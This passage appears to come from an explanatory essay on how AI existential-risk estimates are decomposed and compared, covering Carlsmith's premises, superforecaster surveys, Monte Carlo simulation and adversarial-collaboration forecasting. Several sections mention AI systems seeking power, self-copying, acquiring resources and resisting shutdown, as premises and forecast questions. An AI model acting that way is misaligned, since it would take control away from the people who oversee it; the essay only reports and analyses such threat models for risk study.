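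Carlsmith and nine reviewers Open Philanthropy asked for comment are not a sample of any wider group. Most of their figures are from 2021, and anyone who has since revised their timelines would now have different numbers in their row.

### What the superforecasters disagreed about

A larger set of answers comes from superforecasters, generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. Twenty-one of them first worked alone in 2022. They then discussed the questions as a group, other superforecasters added forecasts, and everyone could make a final update in May 2023.

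| Premise | Carlsmith | Median, working alone | Median, May 2023 | Share of gap between Carlsmith and the May 2023 medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | −6% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | −4% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | −12% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 65% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 27% |
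| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | |
| Median overall estimate | | 0.3% | 1% | |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises. Their May 2023 medians gave a 42% chance that people would build APS systems in a world where aligned ones are much harder to make, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They were far more optimistic about the remaining premises taken together, giving such a world about a 0.5% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, against his 25%.

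This is nearly the reverse of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Garfinkel. An argument that alignment is hard might well move Garfinkel, but it would not move a typical superforecaster, who already thought alignment was hard. About a quarter of the gap comes from premise 6, which largely concerns what would be valuable in a future that humans don't control.

Medians are unreliable for this kind of split. The median for each premise can come from a different person, so the product of the medians may not match the median overall estimate. Between 2022 and May 2023, the product fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%. The shares in the table divide the gap between Carlsmith's 5.1% and the 0.2% product, so they don't explain the smaller gap between his 5.1% and the superforecasters' own 1%.

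The individual answers from 2022 do not have that problem. Nineteen of the 21 superforecasters gave a usable figure for every premise. Of the other two, one put disempowerment at 0%, which has no logarithm, and one left a premise blank. In the covariance split, premise 4 accounts for 45% of the variance, premise 5 for 33%, premise 6 for 21%, and the first three premises together for about 1%.

As with Thorstad, a couple of extreme answers could be responsible. Without the two lowest totals, roughly one in ten million and one in sixty million, alignment difficulty's share of the gap rises from 3% to 15%, but premises 4 and 5 still account for 73% between them, compared with 78% before. Superforecasters therefore disagree mostly about whether misaligned AI does serious damage and whether people recover from it.

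A premise can have a share near zero even when people disagree widely about it. The superforecasters' estimates for the timelines premise ranged from 5% to 91.5%, but the premise contributes almost nothing to the gap because those who gave it low probabilities didn't consistently reach lower totals. One who gave it 5% reached an overall estimate of 0.1%, the same as another who gave it 90%.

Some superforecasters also gave an overall estimate that their premises don't support. One person's probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.4%, but their direct estimate was 15%. Splitting the product into its premises can't show where that person differs from others, because the premises account for little of the direct estimate.

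### Swapping one premise at a time

Using logarithms to split the gap between two estimates works for a single chain of premises but not for a tree with several routes to disaster. The alternative is crux analysis, which replaces one person's figures with the other's, one at a time.

Herrington and eight other participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, published their online tool for this, a map of the AI risk debate, in May 2026. The basic tree has four forks:

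- whether AI makes the catastrophe more likely
- whether most of the danger comes from one AI or from several
- whether a single dangerous AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing
- whether an AI with such a model expects the danger to come about

Users give a probability for each fork and a chance of catastrophe for each of the five final branches. They can choose which catastrophe to estimate and over how many years. The map includes ready-made worldviews for some prominent people, but an AI generated these from their public statements and the people have not endorsed them, so comparing two of these worldviews means comparing guesses about what those people believe.

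The sensitivity view shows the derivatives of one person's total, while the crux view compares two people's estimates, with two bars for each number. The green bar shows how far A's total would move towards B's if A adopted B's figure, and the amber bar shows the same for B. In Herrington's example, A thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if the danger comes from several AIs, and B thinks 15%. Adopting the other's figure would move A's total by 2.2 percentage points and B's by 2.4.

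The total changes linearly with each number in the tree when the others are held fixed, so the length of a bar is the derivative multiplied by the difference between the two people's figures. In the example, the difference is five points for both bars, so A's derivative must be 0.44 and B's 0.48. These derivatives are the probabilities that A and B give to being in the part of the tree where several AIs cause the danger. The bars differ because B thinks that part slightly more likely.

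For a chain of premises, swapping gives the same ranking as logarithms when one person's estimates are at least as high as the other's on every premise, as with Carlsmith and Garfinkel. But the size of each effect depends heavily on whose total one starts from. Their totals differ by 4.7 percentage points. If Carlsmith adopted Garfinkel's figure for alignment difficulty alone, his total would fall by 3.2 points, or 68% of the gap. If Garfinkel adopted Carlsmith's, his total would rise by only 0.7 points, or 14% of the gap.

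The swaps also don't add up to the gap. Carlsmith's separate swaps total 9.5 points, twice the actual difference, while Garfinkel's total 1.5 points, about a third of it. Each of Carlsmith's swaps removes more risk because his other, higher figures stay in place. Log shares avoid this problem because they measure ratios, which are the same whichever estimate you start from. But a swap may be more useful to someone deciding which premise to argue about, because it shows how much a particular person's estimate would change if the argument succeeded.

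Agreeing on one number can also push two people's totals further apart. On the map, a bar pointing left marks a number where this would happen. Herrington gives the example of someone who is more pessimistic than another person about everything except one branch. If the pessimist adopts the other person's estimate for that branch, the pessimist's total rises even further above the other's.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters are a real example. The product of the superforecasters' May 2023 medians is a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's total. If he accepted their 58% on alignment difficulty, his total would rise from 5.1% to 7.4%. If they accepted his 40%, their product would fall from 0.21% to 0.14%. Either way, the ratio between them would grow from 25 to 36, which is why alignment difficulty has a negative share in the log split. Resolving such a disagreement is still progress, even though it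 moves the totals further apart.

### Disagreements that have no premise of their own

Both methods can assign the gap only to premises on the list. One commenter on the map complained that it leaves out whether takeoff (the rise from roughly human-level AI to far more capable systems) will be fast or slow, whether current alignment techniques will keep working, and whether governments will start to take extinction risk seriously. Another wrote that their own estimate was most closely tied to their beliefs about how hard alignment is and whether countries would agree to something like a strong treaty banning dangerous AI, neither of which has a fork on the map.

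The reply to the first commenter was that users can change the timeframe. That helps with disagreements about when AI arrives, but not about how quickly it improves after that. Keeping the tree small is defensible, and the first commenter accepted that too many questions would make it unwieldy. Still, the map already has two forks about what a dangerous AI knows and expects. A fork for takeoff speed or government action would have been just as easy to define.

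Because of this omission, the crux view can miss the source of a disagreement. If two people disagree only about takeoff speed, the one who expects a fast takeoff will probably enter higher chances of catastrophe on several branches. The map will then show several moderate cruxes but not their common cause.

Carlsmith's six premises have the same gap. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith asked Soares how his estimate would change if takeoff were slower, or if it were harder for one AI system to overpower the rest of the world. Carlsmith expected much of their disagreement to concern questions like these.

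If he was right, the 55% share that falls on the last of the three premises may have little to do with how competently people respond to misaligned AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Carlsmith and Soares both thought misaligned systems would cause an existential catastrophe 95% of the time after a fast takeoff and 10% of the time after a slow one. Carlsmith's 20% would then imply a 12% chance of a fast takeoff, and Soares's 95% would imply certainty. The whole 55% would come from their disagreement about the speed of takeoff, which neither of them had put a number on, and none of it from disagreement about how well people cope at either speed.

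## Uncertainty about the premises themselves

Someone who gives a premise a probability of 40% could often have given it 25% or 60% just as honestly. This uncertainty about which probability to assign is called second-order uncertainty, and analysts show it by replacing the single figure with a distribution over probabilities.

The distribution doesn't change the credence, but it shows how far new evidence could move it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A bent coin that lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, with no clue as to which, also has a 50% chance, the average of two equally likely values. Anyone betting on a single toss should therefore treat the two coins alike. But if each coin then lands heads, the chance of heads on the next toss stays at 50% for the fair coin and rises to 82% for the bent one.

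### Monte Carlo simulation and variance shares

An analyst who has a distribution for every premise can use Monte Carlo simulation to find the distribution of the overall estimate. A computer draws one value for each premise, multiplies the values, records the product and repeats this thousands of times. Touzet and colleagues recommend the method for AI risk, where historical data are scarce and the distributions have to come from expert judgement. They warn that the output is only as good as those distributions.

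The simulation can also show which premise's uncertainty matters most. A common measure is the Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For premise i it is

Sᵢ = Var(E[P | pᵢ]) / Var(P)

The denominator is the variance of the total across all runs. For the numerator, the analyst groups the runs by their value of pᵢ, averages the total within each group, and takes the variance of those averages. The index is the fraction of the variance the analyst should expect to remove by learning the right value of pᵢ.

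Suppose an argument has two independent premises. An analyst puts the probability of the first between 80% and 100% and that of the second between 10% and 90%, with every value in each range equally likely. The probability that both are true averages 45%. Uncertainty about the second premise accounts for 97.7% of the variance in this probability, and uncertainty about the first accounts for 1.9%. The remaining 0.4% comes from an interaction, because the effect of changing one premise's probability depends on the other's.

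On a tornado diagram, the wide premise's bar would be 7.2 times as long as the narrow one's. Variance scales with the square of bar length, so the wide premise's share of the variance is about 52 times as large.

Sobol indices describe one analyst's uncertainty, whereas the covariance shares for Carlsmith's reviewers described disagreement between people. If two analysts agree on a premise but are both unsure of it, its index can still be large for each of them.

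### A simulation built from 42 people's answers

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Alex Bates, applied Monte Carlo simulation to Carlsmith's argument. Bates, who has a background in health economics and posts online as Froolow, wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The fund had put the risk at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its strategy.

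Bates surveyed readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk, and 42 answered. In the questions, Bates assumed that AGI would arrive, dropped Carlsmith's 2070 deadline, and asked about deliberate misuse separately from loss of control.

| Premise, given the ones above it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AI is at first much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive to deploy | 72.8% |
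| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI meets situations that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| Its power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product | 18.7% |

The computer simulated 5,000 worlds. For each one, it picked a respondent's answer to each of the six premises at random and multiplied the six answers. A low answer lowers the product more than a high answer can raise it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged.

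The geometric mean of odds across the 5,000 totals corresponded to a risk of 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7% from multiplying the average answers. (Bates converted each probability to odds, averaged the logarithms, and converted the result back to a probability.) About 51% of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, while around 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people in the field had overestimated it because people reason poorly by intuition about chains of uncertain probabilities.

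Bates also checked whether the method produces low numbers regardless of its inputs. When the simulation drew only values within 1% of Carlsmith's figures, it gave almost exactly Carlsmith's 5%, so the low result comes from how widely people's answers vary. Merging the six premises into four barely changed the geometric mean, though it made extremely low totals rarer. Bates then ran the simulation on answers from self-described experts, and on adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers. In both cases, 35% to 40% of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%.

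The headline number is more sensitive to outliers. After a commenter suggested leaving out the most extreme answers, Bates removed the lowest 10%, and the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

### Why the average does not fall

The main reply came in 2023 from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, which put Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive model built with the software Analytica. Users can replace each of his figures with a distribution and choose how wide to make it. With no second-order uncertainty, the model gives Carlsmith's 5%. As the distributions widen, the median total falls to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moves. For two premises x and y, the reason is that

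E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + Cov(x, y)

If the premises are independent, their covariance is zero, and the mean of the product equals the product of the means however uncertain each premise is. (The mean in the Analytica model does slip very slightly, because the model holds the median of each premise fixed instead of its mean.)

When premises are uncertain, the median estimate can fall well below the mean. Suppose a catastrophe requires two events, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four equally likely combinations give the catastrophe a probability of 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The mean is 25%, the same as if each event were known to have a 50% chance. The median is 9%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 12.5%. The catastrophe would happen in a quarter of such cases, so anyone who took bets on it at 9% or 12.5% would lose money on average.

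Bates's own data follow the same rule. In the discussion after publication, Bates gave enough further figures to compare the two kinds of average.

| Calculation from the survey answers | Using arithmetic means | Using geometric means of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average the answers to each premise, then multiply | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Recombine the answers 5,000 times, then average the totals | 9.65% | 1.6% |
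| Multiply each person's own answers, then average the totals | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean of odds, not from taking uncertainty into account, because with arithmetic means the simulation gives almost the same result as multiplying the averages. The geometric mean of odds gives extra weight to answers near 0% or 100%. This raises the average for premises that most people think likely and lowers the average for totals that are mostly small.

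The 1.6% also conflicts with the simulation's own spread of results. If 5% of worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

Bates weakly preferred the geometric mean, which forecasters often use to pool several people's estimates of the same thing. That can make sense when the estimates differ mostly because of noise. But *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* presents its totals as worlds we might be living in, each with its own level of risk. If we don't know which of those worlds is real, the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of their risks.

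Stating the argument as steps to survival reverses the effect. Suppose people survive only if two conditions hold, each with either a 10% or a 90% chance. The mean chance of survival is 25% and the median is 9%, so the mean risk is 75% and the median risk is 91%. If each condition were known to have a 50% chance, the mean and median risk would both be 75%. Uncertainty now seems to raise the risk, whereas before it seemed to lower it. Both impressions come from the median, since uncertainty leaves the mean unchanged.

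### Why the method works for the Fermi paradox

Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that reasonable-looking estimates predict many alien civilisations, yet nobody has seen any sign of one. Each estimate is the product of several very uncertain factors, such as how often life begins on a suitable planet.

Widening the distributions does help there, because the question is how likely humans are to be the only civilisation. Bates quotes an illustration by the writer Scott Alexander in which God tosses a coin and creates either 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that humans are alone, so finding no aliens should not be surprising. Greater uncertainty about the factors makes very low numbers of civilisations more likely, even if the average number stays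 the same.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the risk of catastrophe from AI is 1% or 49%. The overall chance of catastrophe is the average, 25%, and this is what people want to know when they ask how likely a catastrophe is. They are not asking for the chance that the risk is only 1%, which is 50%. For the Fermi paradox, the relevant figure is the chance that there are no other civilizations, but earlier work had calculated the average number of them.

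### Telling safe worlds from dangerous ones

The spread of totals can be useful even though it doesn't lower the estimate. In the discussion of the essay, Bates gave the example of someone who buys a house believing it has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that houses wired by one local electrician have a 50% chance and all others have a 1% chance. The buyer should find out who did the wiring, because a house with a 50% chance of fire needs rewiring at once, while one with a 1% chance needs almost nothing.

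Bates looked for a similar question about AI by comparing "safe" simulated worlds, with a risk below 3%, and "dangerous" ones, with a risk above 35%. For each premise, the essay plots the values in the two groups. The curves for incentives almost coincide, so learning more about incentives would hardly help to tell the groups apart. The curves for alignment difficulty differ more, with many safe worlds but almost no dangerous ones having a value of 20% or less.

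The essay gives two answers about which premise best separates the groups. Its summary names alignment, and says the best early way to tell the groups apart is the chance that the problem turns out to be easy. Its results section instead finds that the premises about deliberate misuse and permanent disempowerment are the most informative. Bates sets misuse aside because it would be a different kind of disaster. That leaves permanent disempowerment, which the essay calls containment and which is close to correction.

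Containment has better support in the data. After Bates removed the lowest answers, it was the only premise whose values still spanned a factor of ten. It was also the premise on which self-described experts differed most from everyone else. But the essay reports no Sobol index or similar measure for either premise, so readers can't tell how much stronger the case for containment is.

Treating the simulated totals as possible worlds also assumes something about why respondents were uncertain, which the survey didn't measure. One respondent might give a premise 50% because it depends on political events that nobody can foresee. Another might give it 50% because alignment is either very easy or very hard and nobody yet knows which. Research could settle the question about alignment but not the one about politics, yet the simulation treats the two answers as identical. The finding that half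 of all worlds are low-risk therefore describes how opinions combine, and doesn't show that there is a 50% chance of discovering that the risk is low.

### What correlation does to the results

Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". It picks each answer from a random respondent, which removes any correlation between one person's answers. The product of each respondent's own probabilities averages 17.3%, compared with 9.65% after recombination. Missing answers may explain some of the difference, but the main cause is probably that people who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too.

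Whether to keep those links depends on where they come from. Suppose the respondents who expect alignment to be hard also expect correction to fail, because they think AI will improve too quickly for either to keep up. Their answers are then consistent with each other, and mixing them with other people's answers loses that consistency. Someone who trusted all the respondents equally would keep each respondent's answers together and arrive at 17.3%. But if the links only reflect pessimistic respondents giving high answers to every question, recombining the answers might remove a bias.

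Correlation also changes what variance shares mean. If the two premises that are each either 10% or 90% are independent, each has a Sobol index of 38%, and the remaining 24% is interaction. If they always have the same value, the total is either 1% or 81%, and its mean rises from 25% to 41%. Learning either premise then reveals the total exactly, so each has an index of 100%, and the two indices add up to 200%. An analyst who reads these as ordinary shares might investigate both premises, even though resolving one would also resolve the other. If one premise is always high when the other is low, the total is always 9%, so there is no variance to divide.

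The covariance split avoids totals of 200% by assigning 50% to each of the two matching premises, but that figure no longer measures how much an analyst would learn by studying one of them. When premises are correlated, no single set of shares can both add up to 100% and measure how much studying each premise would reveal.

An analyst can keep the links between premises in a simulation by using a copula, a function that describes how variables move together, separately from how much each one varies. The analyst could then use the survey's distribution for every premise and still make high values tend to occur together. Touzet and colleagues include copulas among the tools they suggest for AI risk, but note that choosing the right one can be hard.

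### When the list of steps is in doubt

Assigning a distribution to each premise still assumes that the list of premises is correct. In 2023 Bates built a second model to show how much that list can matter. In Carlsmith's chain, each step either happens or doesn't, so the chain can't represent a race between a catastrophe and a solution to the alignment problem.

The new model simulates which of three events happens first: AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe, researchers solve alignment, or some other disaster, such as a nuclear war, occurs. Each run draws new dates for these events from the 2022 survey. Bates kept the probability of each step at its average so that any change in the result would come from the new structure. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

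The estimated risk fell because respondents disagreed about the dates. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one happens, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. A model that uses only those medians always has the solution arriving slightly too late. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution to come first, so when the model draws from the full range of dates, the solution sometimes arrives in time. The estimated risk was also about half as high if AGI arrived in 2070 as it was if AGI arrived in 2024.

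This change lowered the mean, whereas widening the distributions for independent premises did not. The new figure of 6.7% isn't necessarily a better estimate, though. Some of the reduction comes from other disasters happening first, which is not reassuring. The model also assumes that researchers solve alignment all at once and that the solution removes the risk completely, which Bates thinks is probably unrealistic.

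The model may also count the possibility that someone solves alignment in time twice. Respondents could already have allowed for it when they estimated the chance of permanent disempowerment, in which case including the race subtracts it again. The model is better evidence that structure affects risk estimates than that the risk is a third lower.

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project treats the choice between modelling the steps to catastrophe and modelling the steps to survival as another uncertainty about structure. Its members think the right choice depends on which threat is being modelled, and suggest building both kinds of model and comparing them. Their Analytica model also lets users combine Carlsmith's total with broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of disaster have come true. Users set the weight of each explicitly, but the model provides no way to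 check whether those weights are right.

### Reporting how much is unknown

Touzet and colleagues describe six levels of reporting uncertainty, numbered 0 to 5, which the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell set out in 1996. At level 0, analysts only identify a hazard. A single best estimate, such as Carlsmith's 5%, is level 3. Level 4 is a curve showing the probability of each amount of harm. Level 5 is a set of such curves, and the distance between them shows how far the experts or other sources disagree. For a yes-or-no event, each curve reduces to one probability, so level 5 becomes a distribution over probabilities like the one in the Analytica model.

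Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for the higher levels when the stakes are high, and collecting expert judgements more carefully than a one-off survey allows. They advise training experts to calibrate their probabilities, choosing people with varied backgrounds, and using several anonymous rounds in which experts see a summary of the group's reasoning and revise their answers. They also caution that people tend to trust numbers too much, especially precise ones.

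Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that analysts who use a distribution still have to choose its shape, and can rarely justify their choice. He proposes reporting two other numbers alongside probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

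Lohn illustrates belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because four sides could have one. A reasonable probability is 1/3, the proportion of stars among the sides already seen. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides and would close if someone looked at them.

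For AI risk, Lohn suggests that experts divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. If C is the first figure and N the second, belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and probability is C/(C + N). Answers of 25%, 75% and 0% give a probability of 25%. Answers of 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% give the same probability, but an expert who chooses them is saying that almost nothing is known.

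By the same arithmetic, the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project could give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250 and still have the same belief in catastrophe. The sceptics might have had far more evidence against it, while the concerned group had far more ignorance. Lohn offers this only as a possibility, and the reasons the two groups gave suggest that their beliefs also differed.

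Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose two experts working from independent evidence assign 15% and 20% belief to catastrophe. If each assigns the remainder to "don't know", their combined belief in catastrophe is 32% and its plausibility is 100%. If each assigns the remainder to "no catastrophe", the result depends on how the analyst treats the conflict between them. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 32%. Lohn accepts that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming.

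The formula for probability has its own problem, because it leaves out ignorance. An expert might assign 0.1% to the catastrophe happening, 0.3% to it not happening and 99.6% to ignorance. If a little new evidence raised the 0.3% to 0.6%, their probability of catastrophe would fall from 25% to about 14%. Such an unstable figure is a poor basis for a decision, and reporting belief and plausibility beside it at least makes that obvious. Policymakers can get much of the benefit without the formulas by also asking, as Lohn wants them to, how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

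## Measuring which questions would change people's estimates

An estimate based on little evidence could change a lot with the right evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out what that evidence would be for AI risk. Its researchers ask people what their estimate would be given each possible answer to a specific question about the future. They then score the question by how much those people should expect the answer to change their estimates.

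### Informativeness

A question's informativeness is how much someone should expect its answer to shift their credence. The institute calls its measure "value of information", though decision theorists use that term for how much better a choice is likely to turn out if the person making it learns the answer first.

Call the catastrophe U and a "yes" to the question C. A forecaster gives P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), and the chance of catastrophe after a "no" follows from those:

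P(U | ¬C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / P(¬C)

The measure is

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C) ‖ P(U)) + P(¬C) × KL(P(U | ¬C) ‖ P(U))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For someone whose credence in a yes-or-no event moves from p to q, it is

KL(q ‖ p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A big shift therefore counts for little if the forecaster thinks it very unlikely. The best possible question would be one put to an oracle that knows whether the catastrophe will happen. Its score equals the forecaster's present uncertainty, or entropy:

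H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

In base 2, logarithms give a score in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The institute uses base 10, but the base makes no difference once a score is divided by the oracle's score.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the full report on the institute's project with sceptics and concerned experts, gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25%.

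| Answer | Chance of that answer | Credence afterwards | Divergence from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 6.2% | 0.178 bits |
| No | 80% | 29.7% | 0.008 bits |

The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.042 bits. An oracle would provide 0.811 bits, so this question is about 5% as informative. A "yes" would cut the credence by three-quarters, but there is an 80% chance of a "no", which would raise it by less than five percentage points.

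In their matching example, a sceptic's credence starts at 1%, and the answer to a question has a 20% chance of raising it to 3.37% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.41%. The question is about 9.5% as informative as an oracle, even though neither answer moves the credence by more than 2.4 points. The sceptic has far less uncertainty to remove, so a small shift removes a larger fraction of it.

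### How far an answer brings two people together

A question can be informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The institute's companion measure, "value of discrimination", is how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between them. It defines the disagreement between credences a and b as

D(a, b) = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a)

and the measure as

VOD = D now − [P\*(C) × D after a yes + P\*(¬C) × D after a no]

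The two people may disagree about how likely a "yes" is, so P\*(C) uses the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means their estimates should end up closer together, and a negative result means they should end up further apart. Dividing the result by D now gives the fraction of the disagreement that the answer should remove.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence will arrive and puts the risk of catastrophe at 60%. Bob puts both chances at 1%, but agrees that the risk would be 60% if it did arrive. Its arrival would therefore end their disagreement about the risk. If it didn't arrive, Alice would stay at 60% for other reasons and Bob would drop to 0.4%, leaving them slightly further apart. If the chance of arrival is set at 50% as a compromise, learning whether it arrives should remove about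 40% of the disagreement.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute had already brought specialists and superforecasters together in a 2022 tournament on existential risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group's estimates changed materially over four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk.

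The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, and ran in April and May 2023. It had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

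Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other camp, in which both had to summarise the other's view and look for cruxes. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. All but one of the questions concern events by 2030.

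The sceptics' median estimate moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%). Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the arguments themselves probably changed estimates even less than the medians suggest.

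Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In a survey at the end, each camp listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other camp had written about itself. For example, the sceptics knew that the concerned participants expected AI systems with many different goals to seek resources and resist shutdown, and the concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard. But Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves, and some participants still complained of being misunderstood. People can also repeat an argument accurately without thinking hard about whether it is true.

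Such stalemates also occur outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run studies to test their theories, which is much harder when the disagreement is about the year 2100.

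### The best shared question

The question that did most to bring the camps together was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can effectively plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI for dangerous abilities. The median concerned participant gave such a conclusion a 25% chance, and the median sceptic 1%. Of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, this question, in its quick or its slower version, was the best one for 49.

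For the median pair, the answer should remove 5.35% of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues call these two people Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

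The 5.35% is on the logarithmic measure. In percentage points, weighting the last two gaps by the compromise chance of a "yes", 22.2%, gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, a reduction of about 4.6%. (The published figure of 21.48 points comes from taking 5.35% directly off 22.7.)

If the answer were "yes", Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely react, so they would move further apart. They would converge only if METR found nothing and Yael became less worried.

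Even this modest convergence depends on whose forecast of the answer one uses. With Yael's 31.5% chance of a "yes", the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because nobody can coherently expect new evidence to lower their own credence on average, and Blake's hardly moves either way. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The expected gap therefore narrows only if a "yes" is less likely than Yael thinks.

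The question's informativeness for the sceptics depends even more on whose forecast one uses. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but sceptics think a "yes" so unlikely that the question ranks only eighth for them. Rosenberg and colleagues also recalculated its informativeness using the sceptics' reactions and the concerned group's higher probability of a "yes". The median score rose about 120-fold, and the question moved up to second place.

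People also disagree about what a "yes" in 2030 would mean. Some concerned participants thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators were catching such abilities in time. One sceptic pointed out that AI might have the three abilities only in a very weak form. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project thought that avoiding shutdown, on one reading, was much harder than the other two conditions and would take a team of human engineers.

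### What each camp wanted to know

The table gives the median informativeness of some of the questions as a percentage of an oracle's. For scale, a question scores about 2% for someone whose estimate is 20% and who sees a 35% chance that the answer will raise it to 28% and a 65% chance that it will lower it to 15.7%.

| Question, for 2030 unless stated | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% |
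| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities (one-hour version) | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters give at least 90% to a technology that could kill everyone existing by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
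| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| The US government requires testing of AI before release | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 8.93% | 0.02% |

Each camp's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusts would change their minds. This is reasonable, since those people would presumably have seen something important, but it doesn't help identify what they would have seen. The sceptics mostly ignored the alignment researchers. One sceptic said that researchers who think so differently and don't convince them now would not necessarily persuade them by changing their minds.

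Otherwise the concerned group mainly wanted to know about alignment. The sceptics wanted to see whether AI would do something harmful in the real world, and whether anything would be capable of killing everyone. Evidence about one group's uncertainties would often not change the other group's estimates.

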